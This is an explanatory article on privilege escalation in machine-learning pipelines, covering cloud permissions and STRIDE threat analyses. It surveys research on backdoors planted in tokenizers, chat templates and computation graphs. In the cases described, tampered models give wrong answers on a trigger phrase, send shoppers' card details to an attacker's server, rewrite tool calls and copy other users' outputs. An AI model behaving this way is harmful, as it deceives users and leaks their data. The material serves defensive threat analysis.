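# Elevation of privilege in machine-learning systems: how access to feature extraction or model serving can change a model

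## The parts of a machine-learning system and who may change them

Elevation of privilege, also called privilege escalation, means gaining rights in a computer system beyond those its owner granted. A machine-learning system learns from examples how to turn an input into a prediction. Extra rights can let an attacker change or copy what the system has learned, or alter the rules that turn its predictions into decisions. What the attacker can do depends on which parts of the system those rights cover. A working system has many files and several programs, and in a well-run one, no single permission covers them all.

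### One model, from stored data to a decision

The example in this section is an invented bank that scores card payments for fraud. The permissions in the example are real and come from Amazon's SageMaker AI and Google's Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

The bank starts with a data store, a database or set of files that records past payments and marks the fraudulent ones. Google Cloud's reference design for large companies puts a data owner in charge of this store. Data scientists, who build the models, can ask for read access but cannot write to it. They work on a copy in a separate development environment, where they may change the data but not move it out.

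Feature extraction then turns each raw payment into the numbers a model works on, such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the cardholder's home. On SageMaker this can run as a processing job inside a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The job runs under an execution role, a set of permissions that the platform takes on while it works for the customer. The sample permissions in AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* let such a job list, read and write stored files, fetch container images and write logs. The feature-extraction code also computes preprocessing parameters from the data, such as the average payment, and saves them for later.

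A training job reads the features and adjusts the weights, the numbers the model learns, until the predictions fit the past cases, then writes the weights to a file. AWS lists the same actions for a training job as for a processing job. Google Cloud runs the training container by default under a "service agent", an identity that Google creates and manages for the customer's project.

The finished model goes into a model registry, the store from which the bank deploys approved versions. In Google's reference design, an automated chain of jobs, called a pipeline, trains the model, validates it and imports it into the registry without anyone handling the file. Google Cloud's *MLOps* describes a training pipeline that should also deploy the prediction service automatically. An attacker who can change an early step in such a pipeline may need no rights over its final steps.

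Model application, also called inference or serving, means running the trained model on new payments. It usually has fewer permissions than training. AWS's sample policy for hosting a model allows reading stored files but not writing them. Google runs the prediction container under a different account from the training container. That account can read the model's files, and Google warns customers not to rely on it for anything else. With these settings, an attacker who takes over the serving program can copy the model but cannot overwrite the stored original.

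That protection has gaps. A customer can attach an account with wider rights to the prediction container. Batch prediction, which scores a large file of cases at once, reaches Google's data warehouse and file storage through the service agent even when the customer has configured a custom account. The serving program also has to hold a copy of the weights in its own memory, which read-only storage does not protect.

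The decision logic is a separate program, often outside the machine-learning platform, that compares the score with a threshold and refuses the payment or lets it through. In a chatbot, it would include the templates and written instructions that the operator places around a user's question.

### Three meanings of "parameter"

A warning that an attacker could change "the algorithm's parameters" may refer to the weights, to the preprocessing parameters, or to the settings of training and decision logic. A toy version of the bank's model, with the amount $x$ in euros as its only input, shows why the difference matters:

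$$a = w\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b, \qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Feature extraction saved $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mean and spread of past payments, and training produced the weights $w$ and $b$. The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses the payment if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose $\mu=100$, $\sigma=200$, $w=1$, $b=-3$ and $\tau=0.5$. A payment of 900 euros gives $a=1$ and a score of about 0.73, so the bank refuses it. An attacker could get the payment accepted by halving $w$ or doubling $\sigma$, since either change lowers the score to about 0.27. Raising $\tau$ to 0.8 would also let the payment through, without changing the score.

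Halving $w$ and doubling $\sigma$ in fact give the same score for every possible payment, because $w$ and $\sigma$ enter the formula only as the ratio $w/\sigma$. With $\mu$ to play with as well, someone who can write the preprocessing file can do almost anything to this model that someone with access to the weights could do, and a check on the weights file would find nothing wrong. (In a large neural network the means and scales correspond only to part of the first layer, so they give much less control.)

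Training settings include the number of passes over the data, the data's location and the container to run. Changing them has no effect until the next training run.

| What changes | Where it usually lives | What normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model file in storage and registry; memory of the serving program | Training job or pipeline |
| Preprocessing parameters | File beside the model, or inside the feature-extraction container | Processing job or its developers |
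| Training settings | Job request, or pipeline definition in a code repository | Data scientists |
| Decision logic | Code or configuration of the application that uses the score | That application's developers |

Platforms can control access to each part of a machine-learning system separately. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists separate permissions for writing feature values, starting a training job, uploading a model, exporting a model, deploying it to an endpoint (the network address where it answers requests) and requesting a prediction from that endpoint. Unlike uploading, exporting only copies a model and leaves the registry unchanged.

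In practice, these permissions are not always kept separate. AWS's simplest sample policies for processing and training jobs apply to every storage location in the account, and only the longer versions name particular locations. Under the simplest policies, a job meant to write features can also overwrite finished weights unless another rule forbids it. For AWS's feature-processing tool, *IAM permissions and execution roles* tells customers to attach two ready-made policies, both with "FullAccess" in their names.

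### Principals, privileges and service accounts

A principal is a person, program or service that can hold privileges, which are permissions to read, change or run something. Before a principal can access a file, the system should check authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes the request. Authorisation determines what that principal may do. A thief who logs in with a data scientist's password gets past authentication and can then do whatever the data scientist is authorised to do. A data scientist who finds a way to write to the source data without permission has bypassed authorisation.

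Most of the principals in the bank's pipeline are software identities rather than people. A program usually runs under a service account, or under an execution role on AWS. Google Cloud stresses that a service account is both a principal and a resource, because it can have access to a storage bucket and other principals can have access to it. Anyone who takes control of the account therefore gains its access to the bucket. Google describes several ways to take control. A user may have permission to authenticate as the account, may be able to change a machine or automated pipeline to which an administrator has attached it, or may be able to edit the policy that lists who can use it.

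For this reason, the right to start a job and the right to choose the identity it runs under are separate privileges. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, a user needs both permission to create a machine and the `actAs` permission on a service account to create the machine with that account attached. The AWS counterpart of `actAs` is `PassRole`.

Under least privilege, each principal gets only the permissions its task needs. Google gives the example of a role with only the prediction permission, which lets a service account query an endpoint but not control it. Defaults can be much broader. Some Google services create a default service account that, depending on the organisation's settings, automatically receives the right to read and modify everything in the project, though Google advises against this. A notebook, the interactive page on which a data scientist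 tries things out, can easily hold the broadest rights in the system. AWS's sample role for a notebook covers every SageMaker action plus the right to upload container images, delete stored files and pass roles to jobs. AWS also provides a tighter version, but it still allows every SageMaker action.

A trust boundary exists wherever data or requests pass between parts with different privileges. Engineers draw these boundaries on system diagrams, and NoComplexity's guide *STRIDE Threat Model* gives the rule that only processes in such a diagram read or write data in data stores. An attacker who changes a weights file therefore does it through a program running under some identity, and an explanation of the attack has to include how the attacker got that program to make the change.

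### How an attacker borrows a program's rights

One way is to get code running inside the program. An operating system generally gives permissions to a process, meaning a whole running program, rather than to separate pieces of its code. Suppose the bank also reads photographs of cheques. Its feature extractor will load a library to decode the images, and that library can open every file the extractor can, although it needs almost none of them. If a malformed image lets an attacker take over the library, the attacker gains the extractor's privileges. Similarly, if a model file runs code when a program loads it, that code has the program's privileges.

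Developers can split a program into compartments with separate permissions, and an image library is a common candidate for its own compartment. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems that do this, and concluded that splitting programs this way is still "far from being a common engineering practice".

On cloud machines, the problem extends beyond a single process. A program on a Google virtual machine gets its credentials from a metadata server, a local service that issues temporary tokens for the attached service account. By default, any code on the machine can request a token, including a process that runs as `nobody`, the Linux user with the fewest rights. The token also works for anyone who holds it. Google therefore tells customers to protect the sources of a machine's code at least as well as its service account.

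That advice applies to the reference design described earlier, in which a data scientist submits pipeline code and a data engineer approves it, so that nobody can change production alone. After approval, an automated job copies the pipeline definition into a storage bucket, and the program that runs the pipeline reads it from there. It seems that anyone who can write to that bucket could bypass the approval, unless something checks the file again.

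The other way requires no foreign code. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

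The customer never had the right to change that file. The compiler changed it, using code that was correct when it was written. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory licence, and could not state which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that acts for someone with narrow ones and applies the broad rights to the wrong request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could give only capabilities that the customer held.

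A user who requests a training job names an output location, and the job writes there with the rights of its execution role. If the role can write to places that the user cannot, the user may be able to make the job write to one of them.

### STRIDE: elevation as a means

Microsoft sorts security threats into six types, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each type with the property or control that should prevent it.

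| Threat | In the bank's system | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Logging in with a data scientist's password | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing $w$, $\sigma$ or $\tau$ without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Replacing a model and denying it, with no log to prove otherwise | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Reading the weights or customers' payments without permission | Confidentiality |
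| Denial of service | Flooding the endpoint so that no payment gets a score | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Turning a right to read the registry into a right to write to it | Authorisation |

Unlike the other threats, elevation of privilege is seldom something an attacker wants for its own sake. Microsoft's *Elevation of privilege* gives one example in which an attacker finds and uses privileged accounts to corrupt a service, in combination with spoofing and tampering. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Elevation of Privilege (STRIDE)* likewise describes the aim as reaching information or compromising a system. Elevation happens when a read-only account gains the right to write, even if no parameter has changed yet. Tampering begins when the attacker changes a parameter. If the attacker reads the weights instead, the result is information disclosure, and also exfiltration once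 the copy leaves the system.

Elevation of privilege can occur without a change to a model, and a model can be changed without it. A data engineer who is authorized to edit the preprocessing file can sabotage it without gaining any privileges, and a security researcher can demonstrate a way to take full control of a platform without changing any model. Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* applies STRIDE to a small image classifier. It classifies reading the stored model as information disclosure, and modifying it as tampering, spoofing, denial of service and repudiation. It does not list elevation of privilege for either action.

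Anyone with permission to query the bank's endpoint can imitate its model without elevation, by sending inputs, recording the scores and training another model on the results. Two queries are enough for the toy model, because $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ equals $a$, which is a straight line in $x$, and two points fix a line. The imitator could then predict every score correctly without learning $w$ and $\sigma$ separately or seeing any customer records. Imitating a large model takes far more queries and generally yields only an approximation. Copying the model through stolen access gives the exact weights, but it requires a privilege the bank never meant to give, whether to read the model file, export the model or run code inside the serving program. The subject here is only copying through stolen access. Imitation through ordinary queries is a separate problem, which tighter permissions on the model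 file do not prevent.

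## What threat analyses say about elevation of privilege

A threat analysis lists what could go wrong in a system. Designers and security staff usually write one before anyone has attacked the system, by checking each part against a fixed set of threats. Several researchers have done this for machine learning, and they disagree about whether changing a model's weights counts as elevation of privilege.

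### A warning about feature extraction and model application

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly warns about elevation of privilege. It proposes a method for building security into every stage of a machine-learning project and tries it on a system that finds pedestrians in street images, for uses such as self-driving cars. The paper's diagram of the system has 16 elements: two outside sources (one of images, one of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. The processes extract features, generate provisional labels, train the detector and run it.

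The analysis rates how likely each STRIDE threat is for each element. Elevation of privilege gets "medium" for all four processes and "low" for the other 12 elements, which fits the rule that only processes read or write stored data. The three data stores are still at risk from other threats, with "medium" ratings for both tampering and information disclosure.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker with elevated access to these processes could extract proprietary data and manipulate the system's algorithms, leading to "altered algorithm parameters or the disruption of operational logic". "Operational logic" presumably means the decision logic, while "parameters" could mean the weights, the preprocessing parameters or the training settings. They do not specify what permission the attacker starts with or how the attacker gains a higher one, and they give no case where this happened. The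 ratings come from a discussion in which a security engineer judges likelihood from known attack patterns and colleagues judge the consequences, so "medium" is not based on a numerical probability.

They recommend several controls that bear on privilege:

- Role-based access, under which a person's role determines access to model configurations and training data, following least privilege.
- Multi-factor login, with a password, a security token and a biometric check.
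- Policy enforcement, meaning rules for what each role may do and in what situations, which the operator reviews regularly.
- Audit logs of all activity, with automatic alerts.
- Approval of every model update by two roles, the data scientist and the security engineer.

The threat analyses recommend keeping a signed record of how each deployed model was made and banning direct access to weights in the environments where models run.

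Most of these controls apply to people, but the medium ratings are for programs. A feature extractor can't complete a multi-factor login, so requiring one doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the extractor with a malformed image. Role-based access would limit the damage, but only if the operator restricts service accounts as strictly as staff accounts. Two-role approval looks like the strongest control on the list, provided nobody can write to the deployed model without it. It also needs two people, and Zhang and colleagues concede that small teams may have to merge roles.

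Their experiments don't test the warning about privilege, because nobody gained a permission or edited a weights file. The researchers trained the detector on 2,975 street images and attacked it with data poisoning, which corrupts training examples, and adversarial examples, inputs with small changes computed to mislead a model. The poisoning moved the labelled positions of pedestrians onto things like trees and streetlights. When about a tenth of the labels could be changed this way, the miss rate for reasonably visible pedestrians rose from 9.9% to 21.7%, or to 12.8% with defences. One type of adversarial example raised it to 35.6%, or 14.9% with defences. All the defences changed how the model learns. The poisoning result does show what someone with write access to the labels could do, however they got that access.

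### Whether changing the weights counts as elevation

Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* adapts the same six threats to machine learning but treats elevation of privilege much more narrowly, as a breach of authorisation. It defines authorisation as the property that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. If an unauthorised outsider changes information that the model uses or produces, the paper counts this as a breach of integrity, and so as tampering.

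Mauri and Damiani's case study is a renewable-energy company that predicts failures at its power stations. They list nine assets and assign elevation of privilege to three: batches of raw data, the combined stream of training and validation data, and batches of predictions. They assign only tampering and repudiation to the model's parameters and training settings. Elevation of privilege fits the predictions well, because an outsider might receive outputs meant for someone else. It's harder to see why the threat applies to the combined stream but not to the stream of training data alone, and they don't explain this.

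Suppose an attacker who can read the bank's model registry finds a way to write to it and halves $w$. Zhang and colleagues would classify this as elevation of privilege that results in an altered parameter, while Mauri and Damiani would classify it as tampering with model parameters. Both analyses cover the attack, so the lack of an elevation entry for the weights doesn't mean they are safe from it. Counting "elevation threats" across analyses would mostly measure how researchers use the term.

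The label a team gives a threat can still affect which defences it considers first. If the team labels a threat to the model's weights "tampering", it may think first of a signature that reveals changes to the file, whereas "elevation of privilege" may lead it to start with who can write to the file. The team needs to consider both, because the signature fails if the attacker has also gained the right to sign, and strict permissions will not reveal a change by someone who got around them.

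A larger gap in the case study is that it doesn't list information disclosure as a threat to any of the nine assets, so it omits theft of the model file. Mauri and Damiani may have left this out because they define confidentiality by what a model's answers reveal.

### Writing down who has access

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, offer a more exact way to describe access. For a system $S$ with a set of assets $A$ and a set of users and programs $\mathcal{E}$, they define a function

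$$AC_S: A\times\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{none},\ \text{read},\ \text{write}\}.$$

If $AC_S(\text{training data},\ \text{John})=\text{write}$, John can modify or delete the training data. A coarser version uses the access levels "none", "user" and "root", where "root" means full control.

The function describes the access that someone has, whether or not anyone granted it. Elevation depends on the difference, so it takes a second function, $G_S$, for granted access. With the levels in the order none, read, write, a principal $E$ has elevated access to an asset $a$ when

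$$AC_S(a,E)>G_S(a,E).$$

The attacker in the bank's registry has $G_S=\text{read}$ and, after a successful attack, $AC_S=\text{write}$.

The right to run a model does not fit on this scale, because it is not a right to read or write the model's file. Tidjon and Khomh describe an outside attacker who has "none" for every asset but can still query the model through its public interface. Mauri and Damiani put the right to run a model at the centre of authorisation, and someone who gains it without permission has also elevated their privileges.

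Tidjon and Khomh also sorted published attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step. They used the 12 tactics then in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and none of the 12 was about gaining permissions. In one case, Microsoft's security testers entered the company's network with valid accounts, found a model file and its training data, and used them to craft misleading inputs. Tidjon and Khomh's table had no column for recording whether the testers had also needed extra permissions.

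*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, now has 16 tactics, including Privilege Escalation, which was added in October 2023. This tactic covers gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network. The examples range from full control of a machine to an account that can perform one specific function, so permission to deploy a model would qualify.

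MITRE keeps elevation of privilege separate from Credential Access, which means stealing account names and passwords, and from AI Model Access, which an attacker may get just by using a public product. It puts poisoning a model under AI Attack Staging and leaving a manipulated model behind under Persistence. Lateral Movement, a tactic added in October 2025, covers intruders who move on to registries, notebooks and training pipelines. According to its description, AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them worth taking over.

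### Access as a cost to the attacker

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 attack techniques and the access each requires. It distinguishes 11 kinds of access, from seeing only a model's final decisions to reaching every component of the pipeline. It lists three attacker goals (tampering, denial of service and information disclosure) and does not include elevation of privilege.

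Their list includes direct theft of a model by someone who has broken into the system, but it has no entry for an intruder who overwrites the model. Every listed technique for corrupting a model works through the training data.

To score the techniques, Bitton and colleagues had eight experts compare attributes in pairs, for example by choosing which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain, and by how much. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts rated the deployed model file as the hardest thing to reach. Attacks with demanding requirements score lower, so poisoning ranked relatively low, and some attacks that need only ordinary queries ranked highest. This ranking suits a defender worried about outside attackers, but it is a poor guide to an intruder who already has write access, because the scores still count the difficulty of getting that access.

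They also extended MulVAL, a program that works out how an attacker could chain weaknesses together. Their demonstration uses an invented company with a website, a prediction service and a feature store (a database of extracted features). Every hour, a server retrains the model on fresh data from the feature store.

MulVAL finds two ways to make the model misclassify an input. In the first, an attacker queries the prediction service until a crafted input gets the wrong answer. In the second, the attacker takes over the web server through a software flaw, uses its connection to reach the feature store, and exploits another flaw there to alter the training data. The next retraining then changes the model's weights, although the attacker never had any permission on the model file.

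The risk of each path is the product of its likelihoods and its impact:

$$\text{queries: } 0.61\times0.33\approx0.20,\qquad \text{feature store: } 0.71\times0.61\times0.35\times0.66\approx0.10.$$

The last factor in each product is the impact. The other factors are fixed values that stand for ratings such as "low" or "medium", and nobody measured them at real companies. The path through the feature store does more harm but needs more steps, so Bitton and colleagues advise fixing the other path first.

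That advice depends on which of two inconsistent values is used for the likelihood of an attack with low performance. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.71, while the worked example uses 0.35. The example's value is probably the intended one, since a weak attack should succeed less often. With the printed formula, though, both paths come out at about 0.20, so neither ranks above the other.

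### Four borderline cases

An input elevates privileges if it gives its sender access they didn't already have, whether or not the model's answer is correct. An ordinary customer who fools the bank's model with a payment crafted to look harmless gains no new access, because the customer already had permission to request a score. A malformed cheque image that takes over the feature extractor does elevate privileges, because the sender gains the extractor's rights.

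A stolen administrator password is harder to classify. Mauri and Damiani call the theft spoofing, because the thief takes on someone else's identity, and they reserve elevation for attackers who raise their own level. But the thief now has rights that nobody granted them, so $AC_S$ exceeds $G_S$ if the principal is the person. If the principal is the account, the two are equal, and the audit log will attribute the thief's actions to the administrator. It seems best to call the theft both spoofing and elevation. Multi-factor login is useful here, although it does little against a hijacked program.

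The engineer who sabotages a preprocessing file with authorised write access gains no privilege, and is an awkward case even for tampering. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection from changes by "unauthorized third parties", and the engineer is neither unauthorised nor a third party. It counts as tampering only if "unauthorised" describes the change and not the person. Least privilege can narrow what the engineer is able to damage, but it can't remove access that the work requires. A second person's approval can stop the change, and logs can help trace it. (ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with model training in 2024, and how to classify that depends on what rights the intern already had.)

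The last case is a job that runs under a broader identity than its submitter's, an arrangement that security researchers have exploited on commercial cloud platforms. Suppose a data scientist may submit jobs but not write to the registry, while the job's service account may write to it. If the data scientist submits a job that overwrites a model, the access table still matches what the owner granted, with "none" for the data scientist and "write" for the service account. This is elevation because the data scientist has gained the use of a right that the owner withheld, but the inequality doesn't capture it if $AC_S$ counts only direct access. An analyst has to include what each principal can make other programs do, as MulVAL does when it follows the web server's connection to the feature store.

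If the owner deliberately let the data scientist use that account to update the registry, there is no elevation. The permissions may be identical whether or not the owner intended this, so only a record of the owner's intent can distinguish the two cases, and many organisations probably don't have one.

### From a possible attack to a likely one

Threat analyses cover a system well. In the power-station case study, Mauri and Damiani followed the data through the diagram and noticed that the company adds the labels after devices at the stations have signed their sensor readings. Someone with write access at that point could falsify the training data by flipping labels, without invalidating a signature. Mauri and Damiani found this without an experiment, and an experiment on a finished dataset would not have revealed it.

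These analyses don't reliably show how often attacks happen. For the stream of training data, Mauri and Damiani score spoofing at 4.0 and tampering at 4.4 on a ten-point scale, and call both a medium risk. They acknowledge that this scoring method can give inconsistent results because it depends on the rater. Bitton and colleagues' eight experts agreed on what is hard for attackers, but they might be wrong. The published attacks that Tidjon and Khomh counted are not a random sample of all attacks, since many intrusions never become public.

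A path on a diagram does not prove that an attack is feasible. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique in its ATLAS catalogue by the evidence behind it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Other techniques are labelled "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The labels apply to individual techniques, so Privilege Escalation as a whole has none.

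To show that an attacker can use elevation of privilege to change a model as they want, researchers must show that the attacker can get access to feature extraction or model serving and that this access is enough to make the change. They can test the second point in a laboratory without a break-in by giving the attacker write access from the start.

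## Experiments on altered feature extraction and decision logic

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model, and the score for a payment of $x$ euros is now

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz+b)}},$$

with $\mu=100$, $\sigma=200$, $w=1.5$ and $b=-4$. As before, the bank refuses a payment if $s$ reaches the threshold $\tau=0.5$. A payment of 900 euros gives $z=4$ and a score of 0.88, so the bank refuses it. An attacker who can change just one number has several ways to get it through.

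| Change | Score for 900 euros | Decision | Score for 120 euros | Smallest payment refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | Refused | 0.02 | 633 euros |
| Scale $\sigma$ from 200 to 800 | 0.08 | Accepted | 0.02 | 2,233 euros |
| Weight $w$ from 1.5 to 0.5 | 0.12 | Accepted | 0.02 | 1,700 euros |
| Threshold $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.88 | Accepted | 0.02 | 926 euros |

As in the earlier version of the model, controlling feature extraction or decision logic can have the same effect as changing the weights, even though the weights file stays the same.

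Tests on ordinary payments would miss all three changes, because the bank accepts every payment below 633 euros whichever row applies. The new scale alters decisions only between 633 and 2,233 euros. If 1% of the bank's test payments fall in that range, measured accuracy can change by at most one percentage point. To notice the change, the bank would have to test large payments separately or compare the stored settings with a copy it trusts.

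Researchers don't seem to have published recent experiments on altered means and scales, perhaps because simple arithmetic already predicts most of the effects. They have instead studied attacks on the parts of language and image models that do similar jobs. Many of these attacks are backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

In each of these experiments, the attacker starts with either permission to write to a file on the victim's system or an account for publishing a model that the victim later downloads, so none of them includes a break-in.

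### Tokenizers

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number that the model can process. It also converts the model's output from numbers back into text, so it performs both feature extraction and part of the decision logic. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, the list of tokens and their numbers is usually in a plain text file called `tokenizer.json`, stored beside the weights.

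NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes an attacker who can write to the tokenizer file, or to the folder where a machine keeps its downloaded copy. The attacker gives the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", so the model receives an instruction to deny all unauthorised users as an instruction to allow them. The attack also works on output, so that the model produces "deny" and the user reads "allow". The weights don't change in either case. Logs that record only text may not help much afterwards, because the input still contains the word "deny".

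Academic researchers had already replaced whole tokenizers in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023). The attacker's tokenizer treats a few chosen words differently and leaves the rest alone. The attack targets the tokenizer because searching through a language model's weights for the right change would take more computing power than the attacker was likely to have.

Tampering can do more harm when a model can call tools, that is, ask other software to run commands or fetch web pages. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed single entries in the tokenizer file of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. One change sent every web address the model wrote through a server of the attacker's choice. Another turned a request to list files into a command that deleted one. A third added an extra command to every tool call, and in a demonstration with realistic credentials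 this sent passwords and access keys out of the system.

The last of these is elevation of privilege as well as tampering. The attacker starts with write access to one text file and no permission to read the credentials. The program that runs the tools has that permission and uses it on the attacker's behalf, much as the Tymshare compiler overwrote the billing records for a customer.

Divyanshu demonstrates the attack but reports no success rates or accuracy tests. The attack is rather crude because it acts wherever the model writes the altered token. A tester who asked for a web address and read the answer would see the change, but a multiple-choice test probably wouldn't reveal it. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from the tampered one still inherit the altered entry.

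An attacker can also plant a vocabulary entry that does damage only when a developer transplants the vocabulary into another model. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), the planted entry is harmless in the attacker's published model, which passes the usual checks. In one case, the model that received the vocabulary answered an ordinary prompt by repeating the planted token 256 times. A developer who tested that model would soon notice the problem, but testing the published model would not reveal it.

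Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* points out that bugs and careless updates can also alter tokenizer files, so a changed tokenizer does not prove an attack. It adds that the model may still appear to work while it costs more to run.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that formats a conversation before the tokenizer processes it, marking which text comes from the operator, the user and the model. Unauthorised edits to an operator's instructions have changed the public answers of xAI's chatbot Grok. A template is easier to overlook than those instructions because it often comes in the same file as the weights.

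In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who downloads a model, changes its chat template and publishes the result. This attacker needs no rights on the victim's systems. If the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction above the operator's own.

Researchers tested an altered template on 18 models, using factual questions. The template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when the prompt included the phrase "please answer precisely". They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the phrase, on 500 questions per condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. With only the altered template or only the phrase, accuracy differed from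 the original by 1.7 percentage points on average.

An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed this backdoor, however many questions it included, because both templates produce identical text when the phrase is absent. The model then receives the same input from either template, so any difference in its answers must come from something else, such as randomness in how it generates them.

With another hidden instruction, the models put a web address chosen by the attacker into their answers, but only when the trigger was present. With the trigger, they did this about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was inside a comment that readers don't see, and 67% when it was encoded.

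Fogel and colleagues also put a tampered model into an agent that shops on the web. The model was triggered when the card-number fields appeared at checkout, so the attacker didn't need to influence what the customer typed. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached checkout, it sent nothing. As with the tokenizer, the attacker can use someone else's rights, in this case the agent's access to the customer's card.

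An attacker who controls the template may still not control the answer, because the model has to follow the hidden instruction. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in areas such as banking and travel, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model and 69% with another, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. That model often kept to the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted. Changing $\sigma$ in the fraud model avoids this problem because the formula always applies the new scale.

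Hugging Face's automatic scans didn't flag the tampered files. Comparing a template line by line with the original developer's version reveals the tampering, but it also flags the edits that companies often make for good reasons. A company that keeps an approved copy of its edited template could compare against that instead.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, with less consistent results. Its template adds a hidden instruction to every conversation to put any text containing a trigger word into a category the attacker has chosen. The template relies on the model to detect that word. Six open models and five sets of texts gave 30 combinations to test.

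With the largest Llama model, the attack worked on 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of product descriptions sorted into six categories. With Mistral Small, the success rate on product descriptions was 16.6%, no better than chance, because a sixth of the test descriptions already belonged to the attacker's category.

Accuracy on texts without the trigger word fell by less than four percentage points in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was Mistral Small's spam detection, where accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, about the same as random guessing. An ordinary test would have caught that drop. An instruction that is always present seems to be able to lower a model's accuracy even when it doesn't apply. Fogel and colleagues avoid this risk by having the template itself check for the trigger.

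Wang and colleagues also report success rates above 91% on three commercial models. They could not alter those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions. The result shows how readily these models follow such an instruction, but not that an attacker could get write access to their templates.

### Computation graphs

A computation graph is the list of operations a model performs with its weights and the order in which results pass between those operations. An attacker could alter the fraud model's graph by adding a rule that gives every payment ending in 37 cents a score of zero, without changing $w$, $b$, $\mu$ or $\sigma$. The attacker would need write access to the code that defines the model or to the finished model file.

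In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) experimented on a small image model that decides whether a security camera can see a person. They added a branch that makes the model answer "no person" whenever a red square appears in the top left corner of the picture. For comparison, they trained a similar backdoor into the weights of another copy, using mislabelled pictures with red squares. They then trained both copies further on clean pictures, as a customer might.

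| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Altered graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| Altered graph after clean training | 77.43% | 100% |
| Altered weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Altered weights after clean training | 77.32% | 35.68% |

An accuracy test would have raised suspicion about the altered weights, which lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points, but not about the altered graph. After clean training, the model with altered weights gave the wrong answer for 35.68% of the pictures with a red square, compared with 36.16% for the original model, so nothing was left of the backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu understate this result when they say that clean training more than halved the backdoor's effect.

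Even replacing all the weights may not remove a backdoor in the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated backdoors that survived training from scratch on a different dataset. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), describes an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean images. The graph backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time afterward, while a backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. An operator who suspects tampering and retrains the model in the same graph could therefore leave the backdoor in place.

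Graph changes also work on language models. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a change to Phi-4's graph that rewrites web addresses in tool calls. Divyanshu later got the same result by editing one line of a text file.

An attacker can also use the graph to read other users' data. Companies often run several users' requests through a model in one batch to use the hardware more efficiently. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can change the graph before deployment and then sends requests as an ordinary user. When a request starts with the trigger, the altered graph copies another user's answer into the attacker's, or replaces the other user's answer with one the attacker wants. Both attacks work every time the trigger fires, because the graph copies memory from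 one place to another.

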